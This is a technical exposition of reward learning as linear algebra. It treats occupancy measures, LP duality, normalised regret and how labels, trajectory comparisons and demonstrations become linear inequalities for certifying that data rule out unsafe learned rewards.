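# Certifying that finite data make reward learning safe, using linear inequalities

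## Rewards, policies and regret as linear algebra

Reward learning means estimating a reward function from data and then training a system to score as highly as possible on the estimate. People use it when they cannot write by hand a reward function that captures what they want. The data may be expert demonstrations, numerical ratings or choices between pairs of outputs. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind many chatbots. People compare a language model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training moves the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

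In reward learning, the true reward defines success, and the learned reward is the estimate of it that the policy is trained to maximise. A learned reward can fit its data closely and still lead to behaviour that scores poorly under the true reward. When a decision problem has finitely many states and actions, linear algebra is enough to check whether a given dataset allows this.

A reward model is accurate where data are plentiful and may be wrong where they are scarce. Training moves the policy, the system's rule for choosing actions, to wherever the predicted reward is highest, which can easily be where the prediction is wrong. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed this in a toy problem with a single state and a two-dimensional action. Their reward model ranked pairs of actions from the starting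 policy well, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward first rose and then fell. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more familiar example, in which a reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality and the policy then produces needlessly long answers.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which slows the movement but does not stop it. With the usual penalty, the optimised policy is the starting policy reweighted by an exponential function of the learned reward, so overrating a response makes the policy more likely to produce it (*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, 2026). A held-out test set does not reveal this problem, because good test accuracy guarantees accuracy only on the distribution that supplied the test data, and optimisation changes the distribution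 (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, *STARC*, 2023).

### Policies as points in a polytope

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward R(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability τ(s′|s,a). The first state is drawn from a starting distribution μ. A reward received t steps in is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy picks one action per state. The return J(π) is the expected sum of discounted rewards under π.

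As a function of the action probabilities, the return is awkward. An early choice affects which states come up later, so the probabilities multiply together. A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure η of a policy is the discounted number of times that the policy is expected to take each action in each state:

```
η(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)
```

To compute the return, one can add up rewards step by step, or one can first count how often each state and action comes up and multiply each count by its reward. The total is the same:

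```
J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ P(s and a at step t) · R(s,a) = Σ R(s,a) · η(s,a) = R·η
```

The return is therefore the inner product of the reward and the occupancy measure, each a list of numbers with one entry for every state-action pair.

For example, suppose there are two states and γ is 0.5. The system starts in the first state, where it can stay or leave, and leaving puts it in the second state for good. If it always stays, the occupancy measure puts 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 on staying and 0 elsewhere. If it leaves at once, the measure puts 1 on leaving and 1 on the second state. If it stays or leaves with equal probability at every step in the first state, the measure puts 2/3 on staying, 2/3 on leaving and 2/3 on the second state. This third measure is a mixture of the other two, with weight 1/3 on always staying and 2/3 on leaving at once. The weights are not equal because the random choice is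 repeated at every step until the system leaves. All three measures add up to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ). Some works, including *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), multiply the occupancy measure by 1 − γ so that it adds up to 1, which rescales every return by the same factor and changes nothing else.

Which lists of numbers are occupancy measures? Visits have to balance. The discounted number of visits to a state equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from everywhere:

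```
Σₐ η(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) η(s,a)     for every state s′
```

In the coin-tossing case, the equation for the second state is 2/3 = 0 + 0.5 × (2/3 + 2/3). Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these flow equations, and every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) recovers the policy by setting the probability of each action in a visited state to its share of that state's total, η(s,a) / Σ η(s,a′). In states the policy never visits, the probabilities are arbitrary and don't affect the return.

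So the occupancy measures form a bounded set described by finitely many linear equations and inequalities. Such a set is called a polytope, a many-dimensional relative of the polygon. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove by repeated subtraction in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They start with the occupancy measure of a randomised policy and choose a deterministic policy that takes only actions the randomised one sometimes takes. They then subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's measure that leaves no entry negative, which reduces at least one entry to zero. What remains, once scaled up, satisfies the flow equations again and uses fewer actions. After finitely many rounds, this writes the original measure as a weighted average of measures from deterministic policies. A corner cannot be a weighted average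 of other points, so every corner must be the measure of a deterministic policy.

### The linear program and its dual

A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, possibly at several. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal, and finding one is a linear program:

```
maximise     Σ R(s,a) η(s,a)
subject to   Σₐ η(s′,a) − γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) η(s,a) = μ(s′)    for every s′
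             η(s,a) ≥ 0                                   for every s and a
```

Solving the linear program takes far less computation than checking every deterministic policy. An MDP with 32 states and 4 actions has 4³², or about 18 billion billion, such policies, while the program has 128 variables and 32 equations.

Every linear program has a partner, the dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. The dual of this one has a number V(s) for each state:

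```
minimise     Σ μ(s) V(s)
subject to   V(s) − γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) V(s′) ≥ R(s,a)          for every s and a
```

The constraint requires V(s) to be at least the reward of each action in s plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Any V that satisfies it gives an upper bound on the return of every policy. The proof multiplies each constraint by η(s,a), which is nonnegative, and sums the results. With all the V terms moved to the left, the right-hand side is R·η, and the flow equations reduce the left-hand side to μ·V. Hence R·η ≤ μ·V for every occupancy measure and every V that satisfies the dual constraints. At the two optima the inequality becomes an equality, and V(s) is then the best return obtainable from s, at least for the states that an optimal policy visits. Which program is called the primal is a matter of convention, and *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline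 Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the program in V the primal and the program in η the dual.

The dual lets us check that a policy is optimal using only arithmetic. If some V satisfies the constraints and μ·V = R·η, then no policy can do better. (An infeasibility certificate also works by multiplying and adding inequalities, in its case to prove that a system of them has no solution.) The reward appears only linearly in these conditions, so when the policy is fixed and the reward is unknown, they are linear inequalities in the reward and V together. Kim and colleagues use this to describe the whole set of rewards under which an expert's observed behaviour is optimal. The same method can describe the rewards under which an unwanted policy is optimal.

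### Regret, and a problem with three actions

Regret is how much less true return a policy gets than the best policy. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, write the regret of a policy with occupancy measure η as the largest value of R·η′ − R·η over all possible occupancy measures η′. With the reward R fixed, the largest value of R·η′ is a constant, so regret is linear in η.

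Raw regret depends on the units of the reward. A loss of 3 is trivial if returns range over thousands and total if they range from 0 to 3. Normalised regret divides by that range:

```
normalised regret of π = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J)
```

The maximum and minimum are over all policies, under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues scale regret in the same way. The best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every entry, does not change the regret. If all policies have the same true return, the ratio is undefined, but then no policy is worse than another.

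The smallest useful example has one state, one decision and three actions, with true rewards 1, 0.8 and 0. The occupancy measure is then the three action probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle with one action at each corner. The dual has a single variable, which must be at least as large as each reward, so its minimum is 1, the return of the first action. The normalised regrets of the three actions are 0, 0.2 and 1. A policy counts as unsafe if its regret is at or above a chosen limit. If the limit is 0.5, only the third of the three actions is unsafe.

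Suppose that the data consist of ten labels, five on the first action, four on the second and one on the third. The data distribution D then puts weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on the actions. Call the learned reward R̂. The reward perturbation is R̂ − R, one number for each state and action, and a natural measure of fit is the average of its absolute values, weighted by D. For some possible learned rewards the figures come out like this:

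| Learned reward for the three actions | D-weighted error | Best action by the learned reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.12 | third | 1 |
| 1, 0.8, 1 | 0.10 | first and third tie | 0 or 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.13 | second | 0.2 |
| 1.3, 1.1, 0.3 | 0.30 | first | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.32 | first | 0 |

The learned reward with the worst fit does no harm, while one of the best-fitting rewards leads to the worst action. The third action has so little weight that overrating it by 1.2 barely affects the fit.

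### What makes data safe

Whether data are safe depends on the data distribution D, a regret limit L and an error budget ε, which is the largest D-weighted average absolute error that the learned reward may have. The data are safe if no learned reward within the budget has an optimal policy with normalised regret of L or more. A learned reward within the budget that has such a policy is called a witness. With ε = 0.12 and L = 0.5, the three-action data are unsafe, and the reward (1, 0.8, 1.2) is a witness.

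The definition covers randomised policies, but it is enough to check deterministic ones, which correspond to the corners of the polytope. The occupancy measures that are optimal for a given learned reward form a face of the polytope (a corner, an edge or something larger), and every corner of that face is also a corner of the polytope. Regret is linear, so its largest value on the face occurs at a corner. Therefore, if any optimal policy is unsafe, some deterministic optimal policy has at least as much regret. In the example, a policy with regret of 0.5 or more must sometimes take the third action, so it can be optimal only if always taking the third action is also optimal.

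These results depend on several choices, starting with the limit L. In the example, only the third action is unsafe for any L above 0.2 and up to 1. At L = 0.2 the second action is unsafe too, and a smaller error is enough to lead to an unsafe choice: overrating the second action by 0.2 makes it look as good as the first, at an average error of 0.08. The right L can't be calculated, because it depends on how much loss the people who run the system can accept.

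The error measure is a less obvious choice. A weighted average of absolute errors suits linear programming, since a few extra variables turn absolute values into linear inequalities. It also comes with a rough guarantee. Let η* be the occupancy measure of the truly best policy and η̂ that of a policy optimal for R̂. By the learned reward η̂ does at least as well as η*, so whatever η̂ loses in true return, the perturbation must have made up. That gives

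```
regret ≤ (R̂ − R)·(η̂ − η*) ≤ ε × the largest value of |η̂(s,a) − η*(s,a)| / D(s,a)
```

The ratio at the end measures how well the data cover a policy, and it grows without limit as the actions the policy takes become rarer in the data. For a policy that always takes the third action, the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10, so a budget below 0.05 guarantees regret under 0.5. The bound is cautious because it assumes that all the error falls where the ratio is largest. Linear programming can find the exact figure.

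Other error measures lead to bounds of the same kind. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study one-step decisions and use a squared error averaged over the data. They first centre the rewards by subtracting the data-collecting policy's average reward in each context. Without centring, a harmless constant offset counts as error. The learned reward 1.3, 1.1, 0.3 is the true reward plus a constant, so it leads to the right choice, yet it uses up 0.30 of the budget. Skalse and colleagues give starker cases: doubling a reward can move it a long way without changing the ranking of any policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. A verdict of "safe" is still correct, since the definition covers every learned reward within the budget, harmless or not. But the measured error may be larger than it needs to be, and a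 larger budget makes the data harder to certify. Subtracting any overall constant offset before measuring has no drawback.

Under the learned reward 1, 0.8, 1, the first and third actions are equally good, and which one a training run ends up with depends on arbitrary details of the algorithm. Wu and colleagues, who study how one party can steer another by adding rewards, distinguish an optimistic value, where ties break in the first party's favour, from a pessimistic value, where they break against it. In one of their grid worlds, the best use of a one-unit reward budget makes two routes equally attractive to the other party, and the first party's optimistic value is 1 while its pessimistic value is 0. In another, some ties remain however the added reward is changed, so a small change cannot be relied on to break them. The definition of safe data is pessimistic, because one unsafe policy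 among the optimal ones is enough to make the data unsafe. This is prudent, and it also suits linear programming, since a linear program can contain the weak inequality "at least as good as every other action" but not the strict inequality "better than every other action".

The definition compares R̂ with the true reward R, so applying it requires knowing R. That is possible in a simulation or a benchmark, or when testing a labelling plan on a problem whose answer is known, but in most real uses R is what people are trying to learn. For such cases, Regan and Boutilier use a feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards compatible with what a user has stated or done, and judge a policy by its largest regret over that set. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (2026) gives an exact condition for a related case, in which measurements reveal an unknown cost vector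 without error but only in certain directions. The data suffice if and only if any two possible cost vectors that agree on the measurements have the same optimal decisions. By that standard, knowing the first two rewards in the example perfectly would not suffice if the third could lie anywhere between 0 and 2.

The definition is worst-case whichever choices one makes. A single bad learned reward within the budget makes the data unsafe, however unlikely a learning algorithm is to produce it. Calling data unsafe therefore doesn't predict that training will go wrong. Such a prediction would need a prior over rewards or a model of how the algorithm errs. Regan and Boutilier face the same trade-off and prefer the worst case, partly because it gives a bound that holds for every reward in the set. Karwowski and colleagues optimised randomly generated proxy rewards in small environments and saw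 the true return fall from an earlier peak in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, whereas a worst-case definition needs no such assumption.

The definition also assumes that training reaches an optimal policy. Real training may not, and errors in the reward affect how the policy changes during training as well as which policy is optimal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient, a family of methods that improve a policy in small steps, and shows that training on the true reward can stall once the policy has concentrated on a mediocre output. A learned reward that scores the mediocre output too low can avoid the stall and speed up learning. In the three-action example, the learned reward 1, 0, 0 underrates the runner-up in this way, and it has the largest error in the table. Conversely, a learned reward that gives a bad output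 a middling score can cause a stall, even when the best output still has the highest score.

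## Writing the data as inequalities on the reward

Training data limit which rewards a system can learn. For a linear program to use these limits, each must be written as a linear inequality in the unknowns R̂(s,a), where R̂(s,a) is the learned reward for state-action pair (s,a). Together these inequalities form the data system, and a learned reward fits the data if it satisfies all of them. Labels, comparisons and demonstrations can all be written this way, but each requires an assumption about the person who supplied it, and a certificate of safety is valid only if that assumption is true.

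### Reward labels

A label is a number that a person gives to an action in a state. If the learned reward has to stay within a tolerance t of the label y, the label becomes an interval, which is two linear inequalities:

```
y(s,a) − t ≤ R̂(s,a) ≤ y(s,a) + t
```

The tolerance must cover both the person's mistakes and the learner's failure to fit the labels exactly. Intervals therefore require the combined error to be small on every entry. They also require the person to use numbers consistently, so that a 7 in one state means the same as a 7 in another. A pair that nobody labelled gets no interval, so its learned reward can be anything.

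An error budget limits only the weighted average of the errors. Absolute values are not linear, but one auxiliary variable e(s,a) for each pair solves the problem:

```
e(s,a) ≥ R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)
e(s,a) ≥ R(s,a) − R̂(s,a)
Σ D(s,a) e(s,a) ≤ ε
```

The first two lines force e(s,a) to be at least the absolute error, and the third keeps the average of e(s,a) at or below ε, so the reward in any solution has an average error of at most ε. Conversely, if a reward has an average error of at most ε, setting each e(s,a) equal to the absolute error satisfies all three lines. For an MDP with 32 states and 4 actions, this takes 128 extra variables and 257 inequalities.

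Without the auxiliary variables, one would need 2¹²⁸ inequalities, one for every pattern of plus and minus signs. Kim, Zhang and colleagues use sign patterns for an absolute-value constraint in their linear programming framework, but they need only one sign for each state, so 10 states give 1,024 patterns.

Intervals and budgets can lead to opposite conclusions about safety, because a budget allows a large error on a rarely labelled action and an interval does not. In the three-action problem, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, a budget of 0.12 is enough to make the worst action look best. Now suppose that the labels are accurate and that every learned reward lies within 0.3 of its label. The average error can reach 0.3, more than twice the budget. But the third action can never look best, because its learned reward is at most 0.3 and the first action's is at least 0.7. With a regret limit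 of 0.5, these data are safe, and they stay safe for any tolerance below 0.5.

### Comparisons of trajectories

A trajectory is the record of the states and actions in one run. To write a comparison of two trajectories as an inequality, Kim, Zhang and colleagues turn each trajectory into a vector ψ of discounted visit counts:

```
ψ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · (1 if the run has state s and action a at step t, otherwise 0)
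```

This is the formula for the occupancy measure with observed visits in place of probabilities, so the discounted reward of the run is R̂·ψ. If the person prefers one run to another, the learned reward should agree, give or take a slack ξ:

```
R̂·(ψ_preferred − ψ_rejected) ≥ −ξ
```

For example, take the two-state problem in which the system can stay in the first state or leave for good, with γ = 0.5. Staying for three steps gives a count of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 on staying. Leaving at once gives a count of 1 on leaving and 0.75 on the second state. If a person prefers the run that stays, then with no slack

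```
1.75 R̂(stay) ≥ R̂(leave) + 0.75 R̂(second state)
```

The rewards that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, everything on one side of a plane. With zero slack, the plane passes through the reward that is zero everywhere. A positive slack moves the boundary back and admits rewards that score the other run slightly higher than the one the person preferred. A negative slack requires the preferred run to score higher by at least a stated margin. Kim, Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with a large slack and reducing it until the set of rewards becomes trivial or empty.

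Ties and ratings of preference strength can also be written as constraints on the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, write a tie as an equation between the two returns. An equation is a strong reading of "about the same", so it is safer to use a pair of inequalities that keeps the difference within a small band. If people also rate how strongly they prefer one run, on a scale from −1 to 1, Kim, Zhang and colleagues require the gap in return to be at least a constant times the size of the rating. This assumes that a strong rating always means a large gap and that the constant is known.

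The half-space form does not depend on how often a comparison occurs. The usual way to train a reward model is instead to assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one run is a logistic function of the difference in returns, and find the reward that makes the observed answers most likely. Kim, Zhang and colleagues built a three-action case in which the two methods disagree. The person always prefers the third action to the second and the second to the first, but the data contain at least about 40 times as many comparisons of the first two actions as of the last two, and none of the first with the third. When the size of the rewards is bounded, the most likely reward ranks the second action highest. Under the linear constraints, a single comparison between the second and third actions, with a margin, is enough to rank the third highest. A single wrong answer has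 the same influence, which a later treatment of noisy answers has to address.

Writing answers as half-spaces also assumes that people judge a clip of behavior by its total reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, consider two alternatives. People may judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best ones, or by the change in expected return, which also counts the reward expected from the state where the clip ends. In one of their examples, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. One clip has the higher total reward, but the other consists of optimal moves. A person who judges by regret will prefer the second clip, so an analyst who assumes they judged by total reward will write the inequality the wrong way round.

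In the experiments, training people to judge by either summed reward or regret shifted their answers towards the standard they were taught. When people then judged clips from a different game, only the training in summed reward still had an effect. Changing the wording of the question helped in some settings and not in others. So whoever designs the questionnaire can partly control whether the assumption behind the half-space holds. The two standards coincide in one-step decisions, which include most preference data for language models.

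Regret comparisons are harder to write as linear inequalities, because regret depends on the best value obtainable from each state, which is a maximum over policies and so is not linear in the reward. But if we fix a policy and assume it is optimal in every state, the values are linear in the reward. A test that checks candidate policies one at a time could therefore still use regret comparisons, written as inequalities in R̂ and V.

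### Demonstrations

An expert's demonstrations restrict the reward if one assumes that the expert behaves optimally. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. To derive the inequalities, suppose that the expert follows a deterministic policy π, and let V(s) be the return from state s under R̂ when following π:

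```
V(s) = R̂(s,π(s)) + γ Σ τ(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′)
```

These are linear equations with exactly one solution, so each V(s) is a fixed weighted sum of the learned rewards. The policy is optimal in every state if and only if no deviation for a single step ever pays:

```
V(s) ≥ R̂(s,a) + γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) V(s′)     for every s and a
```

If some deviation from π increased the expected return, adopting it would improve the policy. If none does, V satisfies the constraints of the dual program, and π attains the upper bound μ·V. Substituting the weighted sums for V leaves one half-space for each action that the expert does not take in each state, or 96 with 32 states and 4 actions. When the reward depends only on the state, the immediate reward cancels, and the condition compares only the expected values of the next states. Oh's university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives that version.

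In the two-state problem, suppose that the expert always stays. Then V is 2 R̂(stay) in the first state and 2 R̂(second state) in the second. The only possible deviation is to leave, so the whole demonstration comes down to one inequality:

```
2 R̂(stay) ≥ R̂(leave) + R̂(second state)
```

All the rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal make up the feasible reward set. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give both an implicit description, by inequalities, and an explicit one, for problems with a fixed number of steps. In discounted form the explicit one is

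```
R̂(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) V(s′) − A(s,a)
```

where V can be any numbers at all, A is never negative, and A is zero for the actions that the expert takes. Every choice of V and A gives a reward that fits. This shows how little a demonstration pins down. With 10 states and 2 actions, a deterministic expert leaves 10 free values of V and 10 non-negative values of A, as many numbers as the reward itself has. If every A for an untaken action is above zero, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

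The half-spaces of Ng and Russell have two drawbacks for a safety test. They need a full policy, including what the expert would do in states that never came up, and they require the policy to be optimal in those states too. Kim, Zhang and colleagues avoid both by keeping V as an unknown and using the expert's occupancy measure η_E:

```
V(s) − γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) V(s′) ≥ R̂(s,a)     for every s and a
μ·V − R̂·η_E ≤ g
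```

The first line is the dual constraint again. The left side of the second line is the duality gap, which is the difference between the upper bound μ·V and the expert's return. If g = 0, the expert is optimal from the starting distribution, and if g is positive, the expert falls short of the best return by at most g. Both constraints are linear in R̂ and V, and the expert's policy may be stochastic.

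To cope with uneven data, Kim, Zhang and colleagues multiply each reward by the expert's estimated visit frequency and set the learned reward to zero for any pair the expert never visited. This is reasonable when the aim is to learn one good reward. In a safety test, it would exclude every learned reward that overrates an action the expert never took, which is often the failure the test is meant to find. The certificate would then cover only learners that give unvisited pairs a reward of zero.

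### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Real demonstrators fall short. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume several demonstrators, and for the k-th of them an upper limit g_k on how far that person's return falls below the best possible. The constraints are the duality-gap constraints again, with one gap for each demonstrator and a single V for all of them:

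```
V(s) − γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) V(s′) ≥ R̂(s,a)     for every s and a
μ·V − R̂·η_k ≤ g_k                       for every demonstrator k
```

One V is enough for all demonstrators because the best return depends on the reward, not the demonstrator. If every demonstrator's shortfall is within its limit, the V that solves the dual program satisfies every line. Conversely, if some V satisfies every line, μ·V is at least the best return, so each true shortfall is at most the gap that the second line limits.

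Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues assume that the limits are large enough to include every reward in the target set. Limits that are larger than necessary admit more learned rewards, which makes a certificate harder to get, but limits that are too small may exclude the true reward, and then the test covers the wrong set. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them against validation performance. This may work well for a learner, but it doesn't justify a guarantee.

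Poor demonstrators can still narrow the set a great deal if they fail in different places. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew the correct use of only one portal. They measured how far the policy that is best under the true reward fell short of optimal under the recovered reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to the pooled behaviour, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, so data that have passed the test stay safe as more arrive, provided the larger system of inequalities still has a solution.

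### How the linear constraints did in experiments

Kim, Zhang and colleagues compared their linear programs with maximum-likelihood methods on random MDPs with 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.95. In every state, one action had a true reward of 1 and the other 0.9, so the better action was easy to miss. The expert mixed the optimal policy, with weight 0.52, and a policy that picks the worse action, with weight 0.48. They ran 200 experiments for each sample size and measured the total absolute difference between the optimal occupancy measures under the true and learned rewards, which ranges from 0 to 2.

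With demonstrations, the linear programs generally had lower error than the maximum-likelihood method, and a tighter limit on the duality gap worked better than a looser one. Adding comparisons of trajectories helped further, especially when they included ratings of how strongly one trajectory was preferred. With comparisons alone, the linear program's error fell quickly as the data grew, while the maximum-likelihood method's error fell slowly. The simulated person in that experiment never made a mistake, which suits hard constraints and violates the Bradley–Terry model that the maximum-likelihood method assumes.

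These results give the average quality of the policies produced by one reward from the set in each run. For the comparisons, the program picked that reward with a dummy objective, so the choice was arbitrary. A good average over 200 such rewards is encouraging, but whether data are safe depends, by definition, on the worst reward in the set.

### Bounds and features

Prior knowledge can be added to the data system as inequalities. Requiring every reward to lie between −1 and 1, for example, adds two inequalities per entry. Bounds matter most for pairs that the data do not cover, where nothing else limits the learned reward. They are harmless if the learner enforces them, for example by squashing its output into a fixed range. If they only express a belief about the true reward, the learned reward may violate them.

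A stronger restriction is to make the learned reward a weighted sum of a few measured features, R̂(s,a) = Σ wᵢ φᵢ(s,a), where the weights wᵢ are the unknowns. A comparison then restricts the weights to a half-space, because the return of a run is the weighted sum of its total feature values. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill use this form for tasks such as setting pandemic lockdown rules, where a few features, such as the share of people in critical condition, replace an observation of 312 numbers. They also limit the sum of the absolute values of the weights, a constraint that can be made linear with the same auxiliary variables used for labels.

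Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, point out that only the direction of the weight vector matters, since doubling all the weights changes no preference. They start from a box, with each weight between 0 and 1, and rescale afterwards, because the natural way to fix the scale, putting the weights on a sphere, is not a linear constraint. The lower limit of 0 assumes that someone has oriented every feature so that more of it is better.

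Features can make certification too easy. In the three-action problem, suppose the only feature is quality, with values 1, 0.8 and 0. One comparison that puts the first action above the second by some margin forces the weight to be positive, so the third action is always the worst. The data are safe even though no comparison includes the third action. If we add a second feature, length, with values 0, 0 and 1, the learned rewards become w₁, 0.8 w₁ and w₂. The comparison places no limit on w₂, and a learner that puts enough weight on length will choose the third action. The data were safe in the first case only because length was not a feature, so that result would not cover a neural network that can pick up on length by itself.

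### The reward that fits everything

If every R̂(s,a) is zero, every comparison without a margin holds because both sides are 0. Every demonstration constraint also holds, with V = 0. Every policy earns the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the worst one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that this makes the zero reward a possible solution of any inverse reinforcement learning problem. The zero reward is also a witness at any regret limit up to 1, so comparisons and demonstrations without a margin can never yield a certificate, however many there are.

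This does not happen with labels. In the three-action problem, the zero reward has a weighted error of 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82, far above any sensible error budget.

Ruling out only the zero reward leaves many other rewards that fit every demonstration. For any numbers V(s), the reward R̂(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) V(s′) gives every policy the same return, μ·V, by the flow equations. It therefore fits every demonstration with a duality gap of zero. In an MDP with 32 states, these rewards form a 32-dimensional family that includes every constant reward.

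Normalisation is one such remedy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. As they note, a constant reward still meets these conditions, and it does not distinguish any policy from another.

A margin on comparisons works better, and it can assume less than it seems to. Suppose the data are finitely many comparisons, the person's preferences are strict, and nothing else fixes the scale of the reward. Then any reward that agrees with all the comparisons can be multiplied by a large enough number to satisfy any margin, without changing which policies are optimal. In this case, the margin assumes only that the preferences are not ties. If the rewards are also bounded, the margin also assumes that the preferred run's advantage is large enough relative to the range of rewards.

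The experiments of Kim, Zhang and colleagues show how mild that claim can be. With comparisons alone, they used a slack of −0.01, or a margin of 0.01, and kept rewards between −1 and 1. The true rewards of 1 and 0.9 would break this margin for two runs whose returns differ by less than 0.01. But all their runs had the same length, so adding a constant to every reward changed no comparison. Rewards of 1 and −1 therefore express the same preferences with every difference in return twenty times as large, and they satisfy the margin unless the true returns differ by less than 0.0005.

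Margins can also apply to whole policies. If one demonstrator beats another by a known amount, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues add that gap as an inequality between the two returns. These gaps add up along a chain. If A beats B by 0.2 and B beats C by 0.3, A's learned return must exceed C's by at least 0.5. This rules out every reward that gives all policies the same return.

Another approach compares the expert with a policy known to be bad, such as one that acts at random. Among the rewards that fit the data, Kim, Zhang and colleagues choose one that maximises the gap in return between the two policies. They use the gap to choose a reward, without changing which rewards fit the data. The gap helps a safety test only if the actual learner chooses its reward in the same way, or if every learned reward must satisfy a constraint on the gap.

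Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also describe a margin for state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited. For each such pair, V(s) must exceed the reward plus the discounted value of the next state by at least a fixed amount. If one of the demonstrators is optimal, no policy that ever takes an undemonstrated action can be optimal under the learned reward.

The three-action problem shows how these remedies differ. Suppose the data come from an expert who always takes the first action, so R̂ must give that action at least as much reward as each of the other two. The regret limit is 0.5 and all margins are 0.1.

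| Added constraint | A learned reward that still makes the third action optimal | What the constraint assumes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | Only that the expert is optimal |
| Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | A scale for the reward |
| The expert beats a random policy by the margin | 1, 0, 1 | Random behaviour is clearly worse |
| The first action beats the second by the margin | 1, 0, 1 | A strict answer to one comparison |
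| The first action beats the third by the margin | None | A strict answer to one comparison |
| Undemonstrated actions fall short by the margin | None | Whatever the expert never did is worse |

Requiring good behaviour to beat a random policy by a margin does not certify safety, because a random policy's value is an average over actions. The learned reward can meet the margin by assigning too low a value to the second action while still assigning the third as high a value as the first. A margin certifies safety only if it separates good behaviour from the specific unsafe behaviour.

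The last two rows both end in a certificate, but only the first of these certificates rests on evidence, namely somebody's answer that the first action beats the third. In the last row, nobody gave any evidence about the third action, and the certificate rests on a constraint that sets that action's reward lower. This constraint is legitimate for a learner designed to be pessimistic about actions missing from its data, but for any other learner it assumes what the certificate is meant to prove.

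### Contradictory data

Margins bring a new problem, which is that the data system may have no solution. Suppose that a person prefers the first action to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each by a margin m > 0:

```
R̂₁ − R̂₂ ≥ m
R̂₂ − R̂₃ ≥ m
R̂₃ − R̂₁ ≥ m
```

Adding the three lines gives 0 ≥ 3m, which is false, so no learned reward fits the data. In particular, none both fits the data and makes a bad policy optimal. The data therefore satisfy the literal definition of safe data, and a program that only searches for witnesses would report them as safe, even though it found none only because the answers conflict. A learner trained on these data will still produce some reward, and that reward could favour the third action.

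Without margins, the same conflict gives the opposite result, because the three inequalities force the rewards to be equal. Every policy is then optimal, so the data are unsafe. Inequalities without margins always have a solution, but the data can never be certified as safe. Margins make certification possible, though the inequalities may then have no solution.

Even careful answers can produce conflicting inequalities. Two labels of 0.2 and 0.9 for the same pair, each with a tolerance of 0.3, give intervals that don't overlap. A comparison can conflict with a demonstration, or a margin may be larger than the true difference. Someone who judges clips consistently by regret may look inconsistent to an analyst who assumes summed reward. Kim, Zhang and colleagues warn that when preferences have strict gaps, setting the slacks too small can leave no reward that satisfies the inequalities.

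Adding slack restores a solution, but the result depends on how one adds it. If every comparison in the cycle gets the same slack, the smallest slack that works is m, which cancels the margin and leaves only rewards that make all the actions equal. If each comparison has its own slack and the program minimises the total, the smallest total is 3m. The program can put all of it on one comparison, which amounts to ignoring that answer. Ignoring the preference for the third action over the first makes the first action best. Ignoring the preference for the first over the second makes the second best, with a regret of only 0.2. Ignoring the preference for the second over the third makes the third best, with a regret of 1. All three repairs use the same total slack, so a solver may return any of them. A worst-case test has to admit every reward within that total, so the data will fail it.

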